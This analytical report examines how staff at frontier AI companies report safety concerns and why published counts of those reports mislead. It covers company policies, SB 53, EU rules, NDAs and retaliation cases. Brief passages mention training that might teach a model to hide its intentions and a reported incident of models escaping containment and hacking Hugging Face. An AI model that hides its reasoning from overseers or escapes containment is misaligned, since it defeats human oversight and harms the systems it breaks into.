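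The NRC's own staff are a more direct comparison. Employees who disagree with a final NRC position can file a "differing professional opinion", which resembles an AI researcher's formal objection to a release. Lochbaum cites a 2012 staff survey in which only 15% said they would be willing to file one, although only 18% thought doing so would harm their careers.

So at least 67% of staff neither expected career damage nor said they would use the procedure. Some may have been undecided, and others may have preferred to argue informally or doubted that a formal objection would change anything. Removing the fear of retaliation would probably not have led most of them to object formally. The survey covered only one organisation and measured what people said they would do, but it suggests that a low number of formal objections is poor evidence of fear, and that a better culture might not raise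 that number much.

### Which reports fit the prediction best?

The prediction fits hazard and near-miss reports best. Staff often leave many of these unreported, and management usually benefits from knowing about them.

Reports of one's own errors fit the pattern fairly well. The hospital and Danish evidence suggests that trust and legal protection make people more willing to admit mistakes, but good habits also prevent some mistakes.

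Objections to management decisions fit the pattern least well. A good culture should make people more willing to object, but it should also lead to fewer decisions they consider reckless and settle more disagreements before anyone files a complaint. Nobody can predict which effect will be larger. It is more reasonable to predict that employees will take a smaller share of their objections outside the company as its culture improves, provided they remain free to do so.

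## How do AI company employees report concerns, and what counts are published?

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI thinks the company spent too little time testing whether a new model could help with cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), she would normally raise this with her colleagues first, in a research discussion or a launch meeting. OpenAI prefers this because judging a safety concern often takes a lot of background knowledge. Her remark may be recorded in meeting notes or a chat channel, but the policy contains no instruction to log it, so it would probably not appear in any count.

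An employee who is still concerned after talking to her colleagues can go to her manager. OpenAI expects managers to take concerns seriously and promptly escalate them through its reporting channels. Taken literally, this means passing on every concern, but some managers might pass on only the ones they can't resolve themselves.

A report to OpenAI's Compliance team, which tracks each concern it receives, is the first step that reliably creates a record. The engineer can also use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning her name. Compliance manages this line too, so reports from both routes should end up in the same records. Compliance may then pass her concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The same concern could therefore appear in several bodies' records, and adding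 their totals would count it more than once.

She may also go directly to a regulator or another public authority without telling OpenAI. That is an external disclosure, which OpenAI's internal count would not include.

Most people seem to take these steps roughly in this order. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes that they usually raise a concern informally first, often more than once. Almost all then try an official channel before they approach the media or legislators. He mainly meets people who were dissatisfied with their employer's response, so he would rarely hear about concerns that a conversation resolved. Even in his cases, the formal report usually follows informal conversations that no hotline recorded.

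### How one rule lowers the count

OpenAI asks staff to report possible misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or an intentional breach of its safety policies. But it asks them to raise AI safety concerns formally if these "are not being addressed through discussion and collaboration" and need further attention.

This adds a step to the formula for report counts. If s is the share of noticed problems that discussion settles, then:

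formal reports = N × d × (1 − s) × r

Here r is the share of the remaining problems that someone reports. As an invented example, suppose staff notice 200 problems in a year and r is 60%. If every problem needs a report, the company receives 120 reports. If discussion settles 150 of the problems first, 50 still need a report and the company receives 30. The count falls by 75%, although the company is no safer and its staff are no more afraid to report problems.

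If a better culture raised the share of concerns settled through discussion to 90%, the company would receive only 12 reports. To get back to 30, the reporting share would have to rise from 60% to 150%, which is impossible.

The rule is a reasonable way to fix problems, because a ten-minute conversation is quicker than a review by Compliance. The policy also lets staff go to Compliance "at any time", so the rule's effect on the count depends on how employees interpret it. A cautious engineer may wait until she is sure discussion has failed. Her manager may think explaining the decision has addressed the concern, while she thinks only a longer test would address it.

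In its policy, OpenAI also asks people who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was well intended, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, OpenAI writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is true, but this guidance probably discourages some formal objections.

By contrast, Danish air traffic controllers had to report certain events even if they had already dealt with them, which made the count a better record of hazards.

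OpenAI also reviews the two categories differently. If the engineer reports misconduct, an investigator tries to establish whether someone broke a law or policy. Compliance reviews a safety concern by checking whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. Compliance may conclude that the appropriate people have already considered the matter, even if the engineer is right that the test was too short. Comparing the share of safety concerns that OpenAI "upheld" with the 44% of hotline reports that NAVEX's customers substantiated would therefore be misleading.

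Which category a concern belongs to can depend on intent. A team that deliberately skips a test required by OpenAI's safety framework has committed misconduct, while forgetting the test is a safety concern. The employee who notices the missing test may not know which happened, so a published figure for either category alone would be hard to interpret.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on raising AI safety concerns. For Google DeepMind and xAI, much of the available detail comes from answers they gave to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Those answers predate OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies, and outsiders can't check most of the answers against Google DeepMind's and xAI's internal documents.

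| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers | Staff and apparently some research partners | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Not stated |
| What the policy covers | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of its safety framework | Breaches of law or its safety framework, and other safety concerns | Breaches of law |
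| Who handles reports | Compliance, with subject experts on safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | A function that can investigate without management's approval | The compliance or legal department |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with no specified technical protection |
| Feedback | For misconduct, a reply in 2 business days and an update within 30 days; for safety concerns, notice when the review ends | Prompt investigation, with no fixed deadline in its safety framework | A reply in 7 days, an update in 30 and an outcome in 90 | No deadlines |

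Meta is missing because there is little to compare. The Future of Life Institute's published answers include none from Meta, and according to Transformer, the company didn't respond when asked whether it would publish a policy.

Anthropic's entry is so narrow because the policy it published in December 2025 covers only suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). That article is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders who want to raise concerns. Anthropic handles other violations under policies that were not public when AIWI wrote.

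These differences could change the number of reports even if staff at all four companies behaved the same way. Suppose an employee thinks a planned release is legal and complies with the company's safety framework, but is still too dangerous. This concern fits OpenAI's definition of an AI safety concern, and Google DeepMind says its policy covers such cases. It falls outside Anthropic's published RSP policy and the scope xAI described.

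Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists a system for emergency alerts, a general forum for sharing concerns, and an anonymous line for suspected RSP breaches. If Anthropic published a total for the anonymous line alone, that total would leave out everything staff posted in the forum. A low total might just mean that people are comfortable raising concerns under their own names.

The reporting rate also depends on how many people are allowed to report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, where contractors help train and test them. AIWI could not tell exactly how much of Anthropic's wider workforce its policy covered. If it covers these contractors, counting their reports but dividing by the number of employees alone would exaggerate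 the rate, while dividing by employees and contractors together could make it look very low.

Anthropic's RSP is more specific than OpenAI's policy about what happens to the records. The company promises to investigate each report of possible noncompliance, document the report and its findings, and update the board every quarter on all reports, "whether substantiated or not". Including unsubstantiated reports matters because a count of only substantiated ones depends partly on how willing investigators are to agree with the reporter.

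Anthropic also promises to show at least 200 employees the unredacted versions of its Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous its models are. This could increase the number of concerns reported by raising the share of problems that employees notice, since they can only object to false claims they have seen.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. The policy had grown from 3 pages to 13 and wholly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI praised the new deadlines for replying to people who raise concerns, but OpenAI lists them only in the section on misconduct. OpenAI tells someone who reports an AI safety concern when the review has finished, however long that takes. The lack of a deadline for safety concerns could matter more than the policy's length, because feedback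 was one of the most consistent predictors of reporting in the hospital surveys.

### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has set a minimum standard for the largest developers, including those that publish little. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

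SB 53 gives its whistleblower protections to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities probably qualifies, but an accountant who overhears that the company faked those tests probably doesn't. Other whistleblower laws may still protect the accountant.

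SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the near-misses that would be useful to count are much smaller.

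SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a breach of a company's own framework can also break the law and fall under the second ground for reporting. This may have widened what xAI's policy covers. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute that the policy covered violations of laws and regulations, but had not selected violations of its safety framework.

The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. So the boards of the largest developers should now see at least some of the reports needed to calculate a reporting rate, but the law doesn't require them to publish that rate.

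OpenAI's policy goes further than SB 53 in that, as AIWI notes, it doesn't restrict the anonymous channel to particular employees, so the accountant could use it too. But the policy leaves gaps, with no mention of monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or the yearly notice of their rights that employees should receive. OpenAI may do all of these things anyway, but they can't affect anyone's decision to report if it doesn't tell employees about them.

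Covered employees can also take their concerns to the California Attorney General, who must publish a yearly report from 2027 with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. This will be the first regular official count of its kind, but it will be of little use for testing the prediction. It covers external disclosures, which may fall as safety culture improves, and it may combine all the companies into one total, which would hide the differences between them.

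### European rules on reporting and risk culture

European Union law requires better records than SB 53 does. Under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and keep a record of every report it receives. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months after that. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and from 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. An employee who reports a decision they consider reckless but lawful may not be protected.

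The directive protects disclosure to journalists only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. Employees can also report directly to the EU through a secure online tool, which the EU launched in late 2025, according to Transformer.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more directly relevant to the prediction. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. That chapter includes a measure on "healthy risk culture", which gives these examples of what would indicate one:

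- Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can communicate openly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
- People who assess and manage risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to raise them, and understand the framework.
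- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find.
- The company doesn't retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true.

The fifth indicator comes close to the prediction because it treats active use of reporting channels as a sign of a healthy culture. But the Code sets no reporting rate, so a company with 10 reports and one with 100 could both claim that staff actively use their channels. The indicator also covers the company's response to reports. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant would have met the requirement for active use but failed the one for the company's response.

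The Code is therefore not evidence that healthier companies get more reports, because it assumes that a healthy company's channels would be in use. If regulators graded companies on this list and researchers compared the grades with reporting rates, the comparison would be circular, as with the hospital surveys, because use of the channels would already be part of the grade.

### US federal law

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, but it had not become law as of January 2026, according to AIWI. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst, told Transformer that the wording of any such law would matter. A law that covered only threats to public health might protect someone worried about an engineered virus, but not someone worried about an AI system's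 ability to persuade people.

Employees can sometimes rely on laws about financial wrongdoing, for example if a company misleads its investors about safety. But the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act protects employees from retaliation only if they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, not just inside their company. An employee who knows this has a reason to go to the commission even if she trusts her employer. This could raise the number of external disclosures, and perhaps lower the number of internal reports, without any change in the company's culture.

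### What the outside ratings measure

Outside ratings of speak-up culture are based mostly on documents, so they don't make up for the lack of counts. The Future of Life Institute asked companies 16 questions about whistleblowing, including whom their policies protect, who can receive reports, and whether the policies set deadlines. It did not ask how many reports the companies had received, how many employees knew about the reporting channel, or what had happened to people who used it.

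In their own answers, all four companies that completed the section said their whistleblowing function could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. These answers may all be true, but because they are identical, they don't distinguish the companies. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer.

Anyone can check the scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* against the companies' published policies, but a company could improve its score by rewriting a paragraph of its policy. Scoring published policies can also give a quite different impression from asking companies directly. xAI scored 75% for speak-up culture on its published framework, but in its answers to the Future of Life Institute it described a policy with no deadlines, no specified technical protection for anonymous reporters and no explicit coverage of pressure to suppress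 safety concerns.

AIWI's *AI Companies* rates only how much companies disclose, not the quality of their systems or cultures. Its higher standard, "Level 2", would require evidence about how the reporting channel is used, which could include the number of reports, the share made anonymously, retaliation complaints, and surveys of whether employees know about and trust the channel. AIWI adds that a low number of reports is not necessarily good.

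Differences in employees' awareness of internal reporting systems could alone explain large differences in how much they use them. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies and found that a large share did not know of or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. These interviews may not represent the industry, since people with complaints may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity.

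### What numbers exist

No AI company appears to have published how many safety concerns its staff raise internally in a year. AIWI rates OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, and lists none of them as publishing outcomes from their whistleblowing systems. By contrast, AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

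The closest thing to a published count is zero, and it comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The review examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about Anthropic's report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

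This figure covers much less than all safety concerns. It leaves out worries about sabotage that didn't involve a breach of the RSP, reports on other subjects such as biological weapons, and probably anything that staff settled in discussion. The figure comes from Anthropic, and METR doesn't describe any independent check of it.

Outsiders could learn very little from a count of zero, even if it were accurate. Ordinary health and safety reports are already rare on corporate hotlines, and breaches related to sabotage are a far more specialised subject. If a company could expect one such report over the period, it would still have about a 37% chance of receiving none. If it could expect 0.2 reports, the chance would be 82%. A company would therefore usually receive none whether its safety culture was healthy, its employees were afraid to report, or nothing had gone wrong.

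The same review describes an important issue that came to light through METR's questions rather than a formal report. METR asked how much training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning, because such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first indicated that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This wasn't necessarily a breach of the RSP, so it doesn't contradict the count of zero. But it illustrates that the absence of formal reports can be weak evidence that a company's safety claims are correct.

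METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting concerning incidents involving its models, which would make the company's statements about finding none more convincing. Similarly, a count of zero staff concerns is more convincing if the company searched hard for them than if it waited for people to come forward.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed serious failures, according to The Next Web. For eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms. An outside tip exposed a separate failure on the same platforms, which had let a few contractors use models outside their assigned work. Both failures are among the underlying problems, N. To calculate how many of Anthropic's problems its staff reported, one would also need to know how the company found each one.

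The Next Web also mentions a disagreement that a formal count could easily miss. Anthropic had given one of its own models access to internal documents and messages and asked it to review a draft of the report. The model wrote that the decision to raise the company's estimate of one risk was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If they argued about it in meetings, the company may have had a healthy debate on an important safety decision without recording any formal objections.

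Audits may not reveal how many reports employees make either. Anthropic plans to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it has followed the RSP's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the board received its quarterly updates on noncompliance reports without disclosing how many reports those updates described.

Companies publish some numbers that are easy to confuse with counts of internal reports. Anthropic's transparency hub, for example, includes counts of child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, along with European reports on content moderation and complaints. These concern what people do with Anthropic's products, so they don't measure whether employees feel able to speak up, and a rise could reflect more users or better detection.

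After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents involving its models, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a follow-up letter listing questions that the company had not fully answered. One was whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned the company that it was at risk of such an incident. Anthropic could not have answered that question with a yearly total of concerns, but it might have been able to with a dated log that included concerns staff had raised only in discussion.

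## How do NDAs, fear of retaliation and distrust change the count?

Even if AI companies published how many safety concerns their staff report internally, the numbers would depend on more than how staff think about risk. Contracts, what happened to people who complained before, and doubts about the reporting channel can all change r, the share of noticed problems that someone reports. Secrecy between teams can change d, the share of problems that someone notices. Internal counts also miss concerns that staff raise in a newspaper, a resignation letter or a group chat instead.

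### Contracts that restrict outside speech

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing specified information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company. The best-known case in AI became public in May 2024. According to The Information, OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

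Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign. AIWI says this put about $2 million at risk, 85% of his family's net worth. It also repeats a claim from a post on LessWrong, an online forum, that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. OpenAI may have released more, since most people have no reason to announce it.

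Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI removed the policy. But whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally stopped workers from speaking out about the risks of its technology, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

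Senator Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements and how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023. That number would be hard to interpret. For example, zero requests could mean that no employees wanted to contact the government, or that those who did were afraid to tell OpenAI.

In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute. The change should make it easier for former employees to criticise Anthropic in public, but its effect on internal reports is less clear.

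A contract can restrict what staff say outside a company without forbidding internal reports. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. Six of its 13 signatories withheld their names. The signatories wanted AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. By their account, confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, so they could still report internally.

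OpenAI's exit agreement could have discouraged current employees from raising concerns internally too, but only if they knew about it. The Information calls it an "under-the-radar" policy, so it may have had little effect on internal reports before May 2024. By the time it was widely known, OpenAI was already abandoning it, so any lasting effect probably comes from lost trust.

Restrictions on outside speech can still lower r in other ways. An employee may not know whether her NDA lets her discuss a worry with another team, or with a lawyer who could help her decide whether to report it. If she has $2 million in equity, she may avoid filing a formal report because it would create a record of a dispute that could complicate her departure.

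Managers may also take a complaint less seriously if they know the employee can't raise it outside the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that an objection has a 30% chance of delaying a launch if the employee could later go to a regulator, and a 10% chance if she couldn't. Objecting takes the same effort and uses up the same goodwill either way, but without that option it is only a third as likely to delay the launch, so she may reasonably decide not to object.

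But a restrictive contract could also raise the internal count. Suppose staff want to raise 100 concerns, 70 inside the company and 30 outside. A new contract blocks the outside route, so they take 20 of those 30 to the company's hotline and drop the other 10. Internal reports rise from 70 to 90, although staff raise fewer concerns overall and trust the company no more than before.

Breaking such a contract can be expensive. An order bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, from disparaging the company. Louise Haigh, a British MP, said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she breached the order, and accused Meta of trying to "silence and punish" her. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily and must abide by it.

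California law already protects employees who report legal violations to their employer or the government, and it bars company policies against whistleblowing, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. SB 53 adds a ban on agreements that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, though Luskin (2025) objects in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it leaves out contractors. Both laws offer little protection to someone whose concern involves neither illegal conduct nor a potential catastrophe.

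### Fear of retaliation

Fear of retaliation should lower r, especially for objections to management decisions. How much it lowers r depends on what employees believe happened to people who complained earlier, and the facts of those cases are often disputed.

ABC Money's *The AI Safety Expert Who Leaked OpenAI’s Darkest Internal Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He says he had sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. By his account, the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and OpenAI told him the memo was part of why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to his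 dismissal.

Colleagues who believe Aschenbrenner have learned that writing to the board is risky. Those who believe OpenAI have learned not to share documents with outsiders, but have no new reason to keep quiet inside the company. The effect on the number of internal reports therefore depends on which account colleagues believe, whether or not it is true.

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 is also disputed. AIWI says her manager had approved her research on the risks of large language models before executives blocked its publication and pushed her out. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Either account could discourage others from raising concerns, because in both a researcher left after a conflict over research on AI risks.

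According to AIWI, Tesla put Lukasz Krupski under surveillance and imposed sanctions on him after he reported safety problems at the company. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but he was still unemployed when AIWI published his story. An employee who reads this may conclude that winning in court wouldn't save her career. AIWI didn't ask any of the companies in its case studies for their side.

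A more recent case is less related to AI safety. In November 2025, William Huesman, a former Google Cloud director, filed a complaint in federal court alleging that his supervisor had blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct, including frequent intoxication at work. Google had not responded to a request for comment.

The Future of Life Institute found no new publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic in the months after its summer 2025 review. This is weak evidence that employees there feel safe, because there would also be no incidents if everyone were too frightened to complain.

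Efforts to catch leakers may affect internal reports too. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a single anonymous source said in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a custom version of ChatGPT to help trace leaks. The team reportedly gave it access to internal chat messages, emails and documents, then fed it news articles to identify employees who had access to the leaked information.

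Companies have good reasons to look for leakers, who may reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, but the search can also cast suspicion on employees who report concerns internally. Suppose an engineer files a written concern about rushed safety tests, and a month later a newspaper reports the same problem. She is an obvious suspect, even if she never spoke to a journalist. Employees who foresee this may raise their concerns only in conversation. The company would still hear about the problem, but its count of reports would fall.

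### Distrust of reporting channels

An employee who isn't afraid may still keep quiet because she thinks reporting is pointless. *Call on AI companies* describes AIWI's interviews with insiders at frontier AI companies, some of whom suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the company's whistleblowing procedure worked.

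That discomfort is a reason for companies to explain their procedures to everyone without waiting for questions. If only people who might use the hotline ask about it, asking reveals that they might have a concern to report.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting.

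The headline figure includes people who kept quiet about an exaggerated product demo as well as those who kept quiet about a danger. It covers AI workers in general, who may differ from staff at frontier companies. It also covers only silence in meetings, so some of these people may have raised the same concern privately afterwards.

It also doesn't mean that employees keep quiet about 82% of their concerns. If each person had 10 concerns and an 84% chance of raising each one, about 82% of people (1 − 0.84¹⁰) would have stayed quiet at least once, and about half more than once. That roughly matches the survey's results, although they are also compatible with people raising a much lower share of their concerns.

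The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could easily identify problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. This suggests a fairly high d and a low r, at least for these problems. If frontier companies are similar, teaching staff to notice more hazards would help less than giving them someone to report to who can act on those hazards.

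Better data may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The university's ethics board approved the survey, which covers topics including barriers to speaking up and the channels people use. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies. These choices should make people more willing to answer honestly, but they also make the survey nearly useless for testing whether companies with better cultures get more reports.

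Companies may also resist when researchers contact their employees directly. One unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign about whistleblowing policies, according to The Information. The campaign involved asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels, according to Transformer.

### Why public cases can't give a rate

Since there is so little data from inside the companies, one could count public disclosures instead. AIWI tracked 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026, and classed 16 of them as related to AI safety. These disclosures might seem to show which companies' staff have given up on internal channels.

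Some of the 16 cases do concern problems that staff could report internally. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. Former employees of X and xAI said safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could be used to make child sexual abuse material. If that is true, staff in the second case made plenty of internal reports, but management did too little about them.

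Other cases have little to do with employees' safety concerns. One is about slow progress on OpenAI's data centres. In another, nearly 20 people described the US government's use of xAI's Grok model to monitor federal workers. A case about xAI's Pentagon contract relied mainly on a former Pentagon official.

Each case also has anywhere from one to more than 30 sources, so it is unclear what should count as one case. AIWI's *Case Studies* attributes six of the 16 cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list has seven entries about OpenAI and six about xAI. The Future of Life Institute found no whistleblowing incidents at OpenAI after summer 2025, but AIWI's list includes a dispute that autumn in which a senior OpenAI employee publicly criticised the company's subpoenas to nonprofit critics.

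Even a perfectly consistent list of public cases couldn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many employees contacted journalists without getting a story published. Suppose 40 employees of an obscure company and 10 employees of a famous one approach newspapers in a year. If the papers publish 5% of the tips about the obscure company and 20% of those about the famous one, each company will have two cases on the list, even though the obscure company had four times as many disclosures.

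AIWI reports that all six of its named whistleblower cases had some impact on the company involved. Selection could also explain this, because AIWI began with more than 70 cases and has published 22, and a complaint that nobody noticed would probably never have reached the original list. The result is very weak evidence about an ordinary employee's chance of changing anything.

AIWI also notes that the anonymous disclosures from a single year outnumber all the named cases it documented over nearly a decade. Growing fear could explain this, but so could the companies' growth, closer press coverage, and the fact that giving a journalist an anonymous tip is much easier than making a public accusation under one's own name.

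### Secrecy, resignations and open discussion

Secrecy between teams lowers d because some hazards are visible only to a person who knows what two teams are doing. For example, one team might be giving an AI agent more access to company servers while another has found that the agent ignores instructions.

Suppose two companies each have 100 problems. Someone who knows only their own team's work could notice 60 of them, but noticing the other 40 requires knowing about two teams' work. At the open company, staff notice 80% of both kinds and report half of what they notice, which gives 40 reports. At the secretive company, staff notice 80% of the 60 but only 10% of the 40, or 52 problems in total. They also report half, which gives 26 reports. The secretive company's count is 35% lower even though its staff are just as willing to report.

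Secrecy isn't necessarily a sign of a bad safety culture. A company that fears someone will steal its models has good reason to limit who can see how they work. Aschenbrenner complained in his memo that OpenAI had too little security. So a company could take a real danger more seriously and get fewer reports as a result.

A count of internal reports also leaves out public warnings from employees who resign. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and warned in the *New York Times* about the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same week with a public letter saying "the world is in peril". Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* covered both departures. Both researchers may have raised their concerns internally first.

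Resignations can also lower the count, because the people who leave over safety are probably among those most willing to report problems. If five employees each file 4 of a company's 40 annual reports and their replacements file none, the annual count falls to 20 after they leave. The count might rise before they leave, since someone who has already decided to go has less to lose by objecting.

When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", his colleagues didn't seem surprised. One wrote in a staff group chat that they had all been saying this, and another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

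These messages suggest that at least some of Anthropic's staff felt free to discuss a very serious concern with each other. At several companies, employees also used office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss what to do, and some urged senior executives to pause development. An executive who hears this from 30 people has received a warning, but the company may have no formal report of it.

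Such conversations could be a sign of a healthy culture if they change decisions, or if people at least get a serious answer. Encrypted chats are more ambiguous, since people may use them to keep their concerns from managers. In November 2026, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relayed an Axios report that staff at both companies were accusing management of putting the technology race above safety. These accusations are evidence of disagreement, but a low count of formal objections wouldn't show whether the employees had been afraid to object or had already done so in meetings.

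### What can inflate the count

Several people may report the same problem. Members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation, for example, filed about 1.4 reports per event. Duplicates are sometimes a good sign, because they mean several people noticed the problem and none assumed someone else would report it. But a company that merges duplicates will seem to have fewer concerns than one that counts every submission.

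Campaigns can produce a much larger jump in the count. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). These campaigns were public, but organised employees could easily send their objections through an internal channel too. If 200 people submitted the same objection to a planned release, the company could record 200 concerns or one.

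One alarming event can also make reports rise at several companies at once. The Irish Times reports that concern grew at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A company that received more reports that autumn than in the spring might have become better at listening, or its employees might only have had more to worry about.

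The effect of reporting targets on the count is harder to detect. If a company expected every team to file two reports a month, staff could meet the target by reporting trivial matters or splitting one problem into several reports. The EU's Code of Practice treats active use of reporting channels as a sign of a healthy culture, which gives companies some reason to encourage more reports. If leaders instead aim for zero reports, staff may leave real problems unreported.

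### How each cause can mislead

The table assumes that the number of underlying problems stays the same.

| Cause | Effect on the internal count | Wrong conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that restrict outside speech | Falls if staff think reporting has become pointless; rises if they bring outside complaints inside | A rise means that staff trust the company more |
| Fear of retaliation | Falls, because r falls | There are few problems |
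| Efforts to trace leaks | Falls, because staff avoid written reports | Staff have stopped worrying |
| Distrust of the channel | Falls, because r falls even among people who aren't afraid | Staff have nothing to report |
| Secrecy between teams | Falls, because d falls | There are few problems, or staff are afraid |
| Resignations over safety | May rise briefly, then falls as willing reporters leave | The company has resolved its disagreements |
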